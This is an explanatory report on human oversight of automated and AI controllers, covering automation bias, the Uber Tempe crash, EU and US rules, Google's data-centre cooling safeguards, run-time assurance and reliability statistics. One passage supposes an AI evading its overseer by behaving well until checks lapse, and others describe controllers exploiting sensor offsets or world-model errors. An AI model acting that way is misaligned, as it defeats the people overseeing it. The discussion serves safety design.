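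Good automation can also hide a growing fault. Suppose the pumps can deliver 180 cubic metres an hour, the town uses 100, and a leak grows by 10 cubic metres an hour each day. The controller increases pumping to compensate, so the tank level looks normal for eight days. On the ninth day the pumps can't keep up, and the operator learns of the leak when no spare capacity is left. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also check for unusual movement in the plant's variables, which here would include the pumps' running hours.

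Her most serious objection is that a company installs a controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions in real time. She called this an impossible task. The town can check a schedule in a simulator beforehand, but that doesn't help an operator who has seconds to decide whether an odd-looking action is a mistake.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of set responses. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

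### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking other evidence. An operator may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its incorrect advice. An operator loses situation awareness when they no longer know what the plant or the automation is doing, or can't anticipate what either will do next.

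A 2014 meta-analysis pooled the results of 18 studies to test whether such problems grow as designers automate more of a task. Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees within each study and correlated these ranks with the results using Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means no consistent relation.

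| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked and left people worse off when it broke down. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trade-off looked steepest in six studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those studies, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, which only two of the six measured. If this pattern holds for pumps, a controller that recommends a schedule poses much of the risk even though the operator still works the switches. A display that only forecasts demand would pose less.

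The participants were students in all but four of the 18 studies, and rankings can't show how much worse anyone performed. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, regard the selection of studies as reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. Like Perrow, they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road.

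### Do people and AI do better together?

Other experiments compare how a person alone, an AI alone, and the two together perform the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

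Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, show both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

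| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This would explain why human involvement improved results so much in the bird task but worsened them in the review task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

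Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combinations again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

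AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results varied widely between experiments, all of them peer-reviewed, and the experiments may not resemble a control room. Test cars have supervisors mainly to prevent rare disasters, and an average over ordinary tasks can't show whether a supervisor would prevent one.

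### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official findings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

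- The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding one would have taken more than its braking was designed to do. Uber had ruled out emergency braking merely to soften a crash, and relied on the operator instead.
- The operator looked up about one second before impact. She had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.
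- She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The operator's streaming account had been playing a television show for the whole trip. She had a clear line of sight for all 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The case would therefore have passed the time test for intervention, because the test's detection time assumes an operator who is watching the road.

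The NTSB gave the Uber test operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. She had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had cameras facing its operators, but could not document how often managers checked the video. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

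Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, in 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Even so, the results suggest that a simple automatic safeguard would have protected her better than a person who had nothing to do for most of the shift.

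### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a doubtful system because a person will check it. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

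Uber was not a government agency, but its design fits Green's argument. The company relied on an operator to compensate for a known gap in the software, and the investigation then traced the probable cause of the crash to her. Green's worry also applies where nobody is careless. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

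Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that accountability breaks down if people give up control completely. They describe "meaningful human control" as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that investigators can trace to people. Green could accept this and still ask whether the person held responsible had a real chance of preventing the harm. If not, the arrangement makes it easy to find someone to blame without making the system safer.

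He proposes moving the main burden from the individual overseer to institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The best reason to keep people involved is that they can deal with events no designer foresaw. Bainbridge was pessimistic about monitoring, but she held that written procedures can't cover every possibility and that operators fill the gaps. She also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for the expired server records that prolonged the outage of October 2025, yet they worked out how to restart the system. A controller trained only on pump data could not have devised a new way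 to restore a network.

These engineers had hours to work and knew the system in detail, while the Uber operator had seconds to react after a long record of uneventful trips. People seem most useful when a failure develops slowly enough for them to investigate, as many faults do in a water network with full tanks. This supports keeping skilled staff, but is a weak argument for making one of them watch a screen all night.

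The town could run drills to gather the evidence that Green wants. Operators would face simulated faults at unannounced times, and the utility would record how many they noticed and how long they took to restore supply. The drills should take place on a simulator or a clearly marked training display, because Bainbridge warned that deliberately making the real computer fail more often would teach operators to distrust it.

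### What the EU and the American states require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In proportion to the risk, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
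- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's explanatory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. The town's pump scheduler is harder to classify. Its owner might argue that it only saves money and that separate alarms protect the pressure, but a regulator might reply that its failure could leave people without water. Mondaq (2026), in a legal briefing for power generators, advises firms with European operations to work out whether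 their systems qualify. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027.

Article 14 addresses several of the problems researchers have found and, unusually for a law, mentions automation bias by name. But it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The Uber operator had three weeks of training, the authority to take over, and a brake pedal, but an organisation could provide all of these and still have an overseer who isn't watching.

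As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, no US state utility commission had specifically addressed utilities' use of AI in operations. Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry and asked electric, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. Power generators still had to meet federal reliability and cybersecurity standards, whether people or AI made their decisions. Mondaq recommends that generators require a human in the loop for safety-critical decisions. This is prudent legal advice, but it doesn't establish whether that person would catch errors.

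Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's commission followed in September, ordering electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their AI policies. The order defines AI broadly enough to cover a small pump controller as well as a language model. The commission plans to compare the policies with accepted governance frameworks, which makes the order closer to Green's institutional oversight than to a rule about who must monitor a system. However, the order doesn't require utilities to seek approval before adopting a system.

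### Supervising more capable AI

Much of this evidence comes from narrow systems, but the weaknesses it documents are in people, so supervisors of general AI will probably share them. Better AI may even make some of them worse. A supervisor improves a system's decisions only if

share bad × share of bad ones caught × harm of a bad decision > share good × share of good ones overruled × cost of overruling one.

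Suppose a supervisor catches 80 per cent of bad decisions, and overruling a good decision does as much harm as letting a bad one through. If 5 per cent of decisions are bad, the supervisor does more good than harm only if they overrule fewer than about 1 in 24 good decisions. If the system improves until only 0.1 per cent are bad, that limit falls to about 1 in 1,250. A supervisor can therefore start doing more harm than good when the system improves, even if their judgement hasn't changed.

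The stakes can reverse this. If a bad decision does 100 times as much harm as a needless override, the supervisor of the improved system can overrule up to about 1 good decision in 12 and still be worth having. So the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues are a poor reason to remove people from decisions that could cause a catastrophe, though they do cast doubt on whether a person's approval will make a more capable system more accurate on ordinary work.

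The experiments may also understate the difficulty for advanced AI, since they mostly tested systems designed to help. A system trying to get past its overseer, like those in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, could exploit automation bias by behaving well until people stopped checking. Supervisors may also lack the skills to take over. The town's operators can practise running pumps by hand, but people who supervise an AI's scientific research may never have done that work themselves. Bainbridge described an early form of this problem in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants and there was concern that later generations would lack their skills.

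She also pointed out that a person can follow a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods the person can understand and works at a speed they can keep up with, even when this is less efficient. Developers of general AI face the same tradeoff, and competition gives them a reason to choose efficiency over decisions that people can follow.

Dividing the work may be a better use of people than having them approve everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain the correlation. If the town used a language model, the model could search the manuals and draft the pump schedules, while an engineer kept sole authority over when to use the fire reserve. The engineer would make a few decisions that require knowledge of the town, and would stay in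 practice at making them.

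## Engineered limits in place of a human supervisor

If people are poor at watching a controller that rarely fails, engineers can restrict what it can do and add an automatic backup that takes over when it goes wrong. People then set the limits in advance instead of approving each action. A well-known example is the system that controls cooling in some of Google's data centres.

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres. Operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they found that implementing its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked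 whether they could get the same savings without doing the work by hand. Google then let the software control the plant directly. It acts every five minutes, so a person approving each action would have to make 288 decisions a day.

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
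3. The software discards combinations that break the operators' safety limits, and those it has little confidence in.
4. It sends the data centre the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The data centre's own control system checks the settings against a second set of limits, then applies them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The right-hand column gives the most likely purpose of each.

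| Mechanism | What it protects against |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty estimates | Actions whose effects the networks can't predict well |
| Two layers of checking | A bad action that gets past the check in the cloud |
| Continuous monitoring | A broken safety limit that nobody notices |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | The AI staying in control after it breaks a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes to the equipment during a handover |
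| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Acting on old readings or losing contact |
| Fixed rules as a backup | Having nothing to run the plant once the AI is off |
| Human override | Problems that operators notice and the software misses |

Google also deliberately kept the controller within a narrow operating envelope, the range of conditions and settings in which engineers have shown a system to be acceptably safe. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the energy savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

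By the company's own figures, the plant used about 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling when direct control began, and about 30 per cent less nine months later. Both figures are measured against the plant's past performance, so other changes at the data centres could explain part of the saving.

Google appears to have published little since 2018 about whether the controller is still running or how far its limits have widened. DeepMind researchers wrote in 2022 that it used reinforcement learning, but Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that it wasn't ordinary predictive control. The safety mechanisms would work in much the same way with either method.

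### Limits on actions and limits on readings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of how such limits work. It reports tests of a similar controller at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and fixed rules from the equipment company Trane ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

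The learned controller cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. This is better evidence than Google's comparison with the past, because both controllers ran in the same season. But as Rawat points out, the trials were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. An action limit might keep a chiller's temperature setting between 40 and 52°F. Software can guarantee this by checking each setting before sending it. A reading limit might require the plant's water to stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. The water temperature also depends on the weather and how many people are in the building, so the controller has to predict it and may be wrong.

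Ten neural networks made each prediction. They had the same design and training data but started from different random values. The controller kept an action only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the limit is 45°F and the controller checks each action's average predicted temperature plus one standard deviation. An action with an average of 44.3°F and a standard deviation of 0.4°F comes to 44.7°F, so it passes. An action with an average of 44.0°F and a standard deviation of 1.5°F comes to 45.5°F, so the controller discards it even though its average is lower.

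This margin measures how much the networks disagree, which can differ from how wrong they are. If a faulty sensor gave all ten the same bad data, their predictions could agree and still be wrong. Luo and colleagues also found that early versions of the model often ignored the controller's actions. Trane's rules had rarely varied some settings, so the networks could achieve a low average error without learning what those settings did. But a network that ignores an action can't be used to check whether the action is safe. The researchers discovered the problem by changing one input at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts and past data led them to expect.

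Some decisions also needed a longer forecast than the model could make. Each chiller could turn on or off at most once every two hours, so turning one off required predicting whether the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. The researchers used hand-written rules for this decision.

Writing the limits was difficult too. Building managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that Trane's rules sometimes called for. The researchers and Trane had to revise the limits during the trials, so people still did a lot of oversight, though little of it involved approving actions.

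When no permitted action remained, or a reading went too far past its limit, Trane's rules took over automatically. Either company could also turn the learned controller off by hand, and somebody at Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume.

### Run-time assurance

Both cooling controllers use a form of run-time assurance, in which simple, trusted software supervises a controller that nobody has proved safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has four parts: the untrusted controller, a monitor, a switching rule and a trusted fallback. They work together as follows:

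1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out the worst state the system could reach before the next check.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

The monitor only has to determine whether the fallback could still rescue the system after the action, which is usually much easier than judging whether the action is a good one. A simple program can therefore supervise a controller that schedules pumps far better than it could.

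Suppose the town keeps its old pumping rules as a fallback. On a busy evening people use 150 cubic metres of water an hour. The monitor checks the tank every five minutes, and the pumps take ten minutes to reach full output. The tank holds a fire reserve of 400 cubic metres, so the fallback has to take over by the time the level reaches

reserve + water use × (time between checks + time for the pumps to start) = 400 + 150 × 0.25 = 437.5 cubic metres.

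An engineer at home who needs 70 minutes to respond would need an alarm at 575 cubic metres. With the automatic fallback, the controller can safely use another 137.5 cubic metres of the tank while it waits for cheap electricity. The town would save more money and depend less on an engineer waking up to an alarm.

The calculation assumes that the fallback can hold the water level once it is running. If all the pumps work, they deliver 180 cubic metres an hour and the tank starts to refill. If one has failed and the rest deliver only 120, the tank keeps losing 30 cubic metres an hour. With three more hours of heavy demand, the monitor would have to switch while the tank still held 527.5 cubic metres, 90 more than if all the pumps worked, so it needs data on which pumps are working.

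More generally, run-time assurance depends on four conditions:

- Engineers know the safe region, meaning the states from which the fallback can prevent harm.
- The measurements reliably show whether the system is inside that region.
- The fallback can reach a safe state in time. A safe state is one in which people can leave the system without causing harm.
- The monitor is independent enough that whatever makes the controller fail doesn't also mislead or disable the monitor.

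The monitor also needs the power to intervene, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit lacked.

The method can work with a general model in a narrow job because the monitor makes no assumptions about how the untrusted controller reaches its decisions. Dai and colleagues argue that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint, and that a separate process has to govern whatever a generative model proposes. The town could instruct a language model to "never touch the fire reserve", but the monitor would provide the protection. Dai and colleagues also recommend that engineers expand a system's autonomy only when each part of its safety has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person to handle escalation.

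### Cooling plant and power grids

Cooling plant meets most of the four conditions. Engineers know what temperatures servers can tolerate. In the safe state, the plant keeps running under the old rules, because the servers would soon overheat if cooling stopped. If the old rules failed as well, operators could shut the servers down, which would be expensive and disruptive but would remove the source of the heat.

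Engineered limits are weaker where they depend on accurate measurement. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water was allowed to reach at most 45°F. The learned controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which still gave a reading of 45°F in the main pipe. If the chiller's sensor was wrong, this saved energy without breaking the limit. But if the main sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and any monitor that used the same sensor would have missed the violation. Google's second check runs at the data centre, so a fault in the cloud needn't disable it, but Gamble and Gao don't say whether the two checks use separate sensors.

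A power grid is harder because the fallback has to keep it running. A shutdown would stop the controller's mistakes but would also cut power to homes and hospitals, and restarting a whole grid can take many hours, partly because most power stations need electricity to start.

Protecting each part separately may also fail to protect the whole. The city described earlier uses 150 megawatts, supplied by three lines that can each carry 80. If two lines fail, the last has to carry all 150, so its relay disconnects it to prevent damage. This leaves the line in a safe state but blacks out the city. To prevent the blackout, the fallback would have to cut off customers using at least 70 megawatts before the relay acted, which would still harm those customers.

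The safe region of a grid also changes with demand, the weather and which lines are in service. Su and colleagues distinguish methods that can enforce a limit from those that only encourage a controller to respect it. Projection, for example, replaces a forbidden action with a nearby permitted one, while a penalty for voltages more than 5 per cent from their target only discourages violations. Su and colleagues warn that even methods that can enforce a limit may fail on a real grid, partly because demand and renewable generation are uncertain.

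Some controllers on a grid have a usable off switch. If a learned controller runs one battery, a monitor can disconnect that battery, because a grid that follows the N−1 rule can cope with losing any single component. If the same software runs fifty batteries, disconnecting them all could cause the disturbance the monitor was meant to prevent. The grid operator could give each battery its own controller and monitor, but if the controllers all ran the same model, one flaw might still disable all fifty.

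### How much does another layer help?

Engineers often add layers of protection so that one catches what another misses. Suppose the town has a monitor that can switch to the old pumping rules, and a separate float switch that starts the pumps if the tank gets too low. Each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

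Now suppose 10 per cent of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that stops both, such as a power cut at the pumping station. This is a common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each layer fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009. The chance that both fail is about

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081, or roughly 1 in 925.

The second layer still helps, but both layers fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the town needed this protection ten times a year, it could expect both to fail about once in 93 years instead of once in 1,000 years.

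| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails when needed |
| --- | --- |
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three layers, 10% of failures shared by all three | 1 in 999 |
| Two layers, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 1,694 |

Adding a third layer with the same shared weakness barely improves on two. Halving the shared failures helps much more and may require only a battery for the float switch.

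Google's eight mechanisms should therefore not be counted as eight independent barriers. Some only work together, since monitoring is of little use without a fallback. Others could fail together if they relied on the same sensors. The numbers in the table are also only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them, and a new controller has little history from which to estimate failures that happen once in 100 demands (see *How much operating evidence justifies less supervision*).

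### Reactors that need no operator action

10 CFR Part 53, a new US framework for licensing commercial reactors, includes a rule for plants whose safety doesn't depend on operator action. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) affirmed the final version of Part 53 on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), more than a year before the deadline set by Congress (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Part 53 took effect on 29 April, and companies can choose whether to use it (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*).

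The rule calls such a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The criteria appear in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. In simplified form, the company has to show that:

- the plant meets its safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident;
- a systematic risk assessment supports this;
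- none of the functions needed for safety relies on human action;
- credible human mistakes can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures don't require anyone to operate them by hand;
- the plant's defence in depth, its use of several layers of protection, doesn't need important human actions either.

A design can meet the fourth criterion by relying on physics, such as when hot coolant rises and cooler coolant replaces it without a pump. It can also use engineered protection against human error.

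These plants still have operators. *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires them to be qualified to understand the plant's data, evaluate an emergency, start a shutdown, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities. The company must also ensure that the design continues to meet the original criteria.

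The new rules change how the government licenses and counts these operators. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, a general licence covers anyone employed in the role who follows its conditions, so operators needn't apply to the NRC individually. The company trains and examines them, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence. The older rules set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) explains that Part 53 instead lets each applicant propose a staffing plan for approval. The NRC's *Part 53* summary says the framework also allows for remote operation and for plants that automatically adjust their output to match demand.

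The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* describes the new kind of operator as a significant improvement for smaller or more autonomous plants, for which staffing rules written for large reactors can be a major cost. A sceptic might worry more that the NRC's Part 53 rule drops the single-failure criterion, which concerns whether a plant can still perform a safety function after losing one component. The NRC replaces it with a broader assessment of how likely and how serious each failure is. This could direct attention to the failures that matter most, but it relies heavily on the assessment being right. An assessor who missed the shared cause in the town's two layers would estimate the chance of both failing at 1 in 10,000 when it was actually 1 in 925.

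Part 53 is also too new for anyone to know how well its approach works in practice, and the NRC adopted it during what K&L Gates calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, so the details could change. But its test of whether people have to act to prevent harm is useful for autonomous systems generally. The town could apply it to its water supply. A tank on a hill supplies water by gravity during a power cut, and an overflow pipe prevents it from bursting if the pumps don't stop. Neither depends on an alert operator. The town should also check that its learned controller can't disable these protections, which matters less for a conventional reactor.

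### Extending the limits to advanced AI

Some researchers want similar safeguards for advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a system with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

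Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aims to develop a "gatekeeper", which would use a world model and mathematical proofs to keep another AI within safe limits in a particular application, such as managing an energy network.

Luo and colleagues' filter was a modest version of this idea. It used neural networks as the world model and limits on readings as the specification, but the researchers had no proof that its predictions were correct. For the town, a verifier might prove that a schedule keeps the tank above 400 cubic metres for any water use up to 150 cubic metres an hour, even if any one pump fails. The proof would cover every case within those bounds, including combinations no engineer had thought to simulate.

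The main objection is that the world model may be wrong, like the digital twin that left out burst mains. The proof can then be perfectly valid and the tank will still empty. Roughly,

chance of harm = chance of harm if the model is right + chance the model is wrong × chance of harm if it is wrong.

Suppose the proof limits the risk of harm to one in a million if the model is complete, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is missing something important, and a 10 per cent chance of harm if it is. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000, and making the proven limit a thousand times lower would hardly change it. As with layers of protection, the total depends more on whether the shared assumption holds than on the calculations based on it.

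Supporters can reply that a world model is easier for people to examine than the AI it constrains, and that it can include a wide range of possible errors. A monitor can also check the model while the system runs. If the model predicts that the tank will lose at most 12.5 cubic metres in five minutes and the tank loses 50, the monitor can detect the error. It could then switch to the fallback, the old pumping rules, but these can't close a valve on a burst main. Detecting an error in the world model helps only if the fallback works in the situation the model left out.

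A capable planner can make a model's errors more dangerous because it searches for plans that look good according to the model. Luo and colleagues' controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings at each step. If a model misclassified one dangerous combination as safe in every 10,000, ten of the 100,000 would get through. If the same error also made them look cheap, the controller would tend to choose one of them. Better optimisation would then lead to worse decisions, even without any intent to deceive.

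These problems are manageable for pumps, because engineers understand how water moves and can test their model against measurements. They are much harder for a general AI whose actions affect people. Its world model would have to predict how people respond, including people who are trying to exploit it. Its specification would also have to define harm in all those situations, even though building managers had trouble listing the limits for a single cooling plant.

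A gatekeeper could still make a general model much safer in a narrow job. The town might let a language model propose pump settings, as long as every setting passed through the gatekeeper and the model had no other way to affect the world. The gatekeeper would help much less if the town asked the model whether to rebuild its water system. Any harm would come from what people did with the advice, and nobody has a world model they could use to prove what people will do.

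## How much operating evidence justifies less supervision

Engineers can estimate how often a controller fails by running it and counting the failures, but ten years without a failure proves less than most people would expect. If the town's pump controller runs that long without draining the fire reserve, the town might reasonably ask whether it still needs a night operator.

### What a failure-free record proves

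Suppose the controller fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e<sup>−λn</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n.

If a controller completes n trials without a failure, statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate. A controller that failed more often than this would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

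Ten years is 87,600 hours, so the bound is one failure in 29,200 hours, or one every 3.3 years. A controller that drained the reserve every four years on average would still have an 8 per cent chance of going ten years without draining it.

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million hours, the town would need three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years at one plant. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a software architect whose driver-assistance systems have a much stricter target of one failure in 100 million hours. Showing that they meet it would take 300 million hours without a failure. A million cars driven for an hour a day could reach that total in 300 days, but only after people had bought the cars.

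For equipment that acts only when needed, n is the number of demands, meaning the times it is called on to act. The town would need 300 demands without a failure to show that its float switch fails less than once in 100. At ten real demands a year, this would take 30 years, but an engineer could trigger the switch deliberately once a day and finish within a year.

The rule depends on three assumptions:

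- Conditions stay the same. Suppose the controller fails only in heatwaves, which take up 100 hours a year. If they later take up 300 hours a year, the ten-year record rules out only failures more frequent than about one every 13 months.
- The system stays the same. Hours run by an old version count towards the new one only if the two behave alike.
- The exposure is representative. A hundred plants could collect three million hours in under three and a half years, but if they all had mild summers, none of those hours would test the controller in a heatwave.

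### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little even perfect test results can establish. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should put the chance of another t clean hours at

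t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure for a given time therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running that long again without failure. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one over 30 years.

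Finding and fixing faults during testing gives diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 time units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

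A supplier's good history is limited evidence that its next product will meet its targets. If all ten of its earlier products met theirs, an observer with no other information should assign an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. That estimate assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable software can exist, but they claim that nobody can know a program is that reliable until it has run for a very long time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty, though it recommends statistical testing.

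Adding separate protection reduces how reliable the software needs to be. When the 1993 paper was published, British nuclear guidance did not let designers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add such protection. If the town's automatic fallback fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the controller can need it once in 10,000 hours and the tank will still drain only once in a million hours. Showing this takes 30,000 hours of operation, or about three and a half years, in which the fallback is never needed, plus 300 tests of the fallback without a failure. Having the fallback greatly reduces the evidence required, but this advantage disappears if the controller and the fallback tend to fail together.

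### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a controller from simulations or similar plants before it starts work. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with the operating record. But the standard method needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers have beliefs that detailed.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to specify only part of a prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the assessor states a limited belief, then uses the full distribution that fits that belief and gives the most pessimistic answer.

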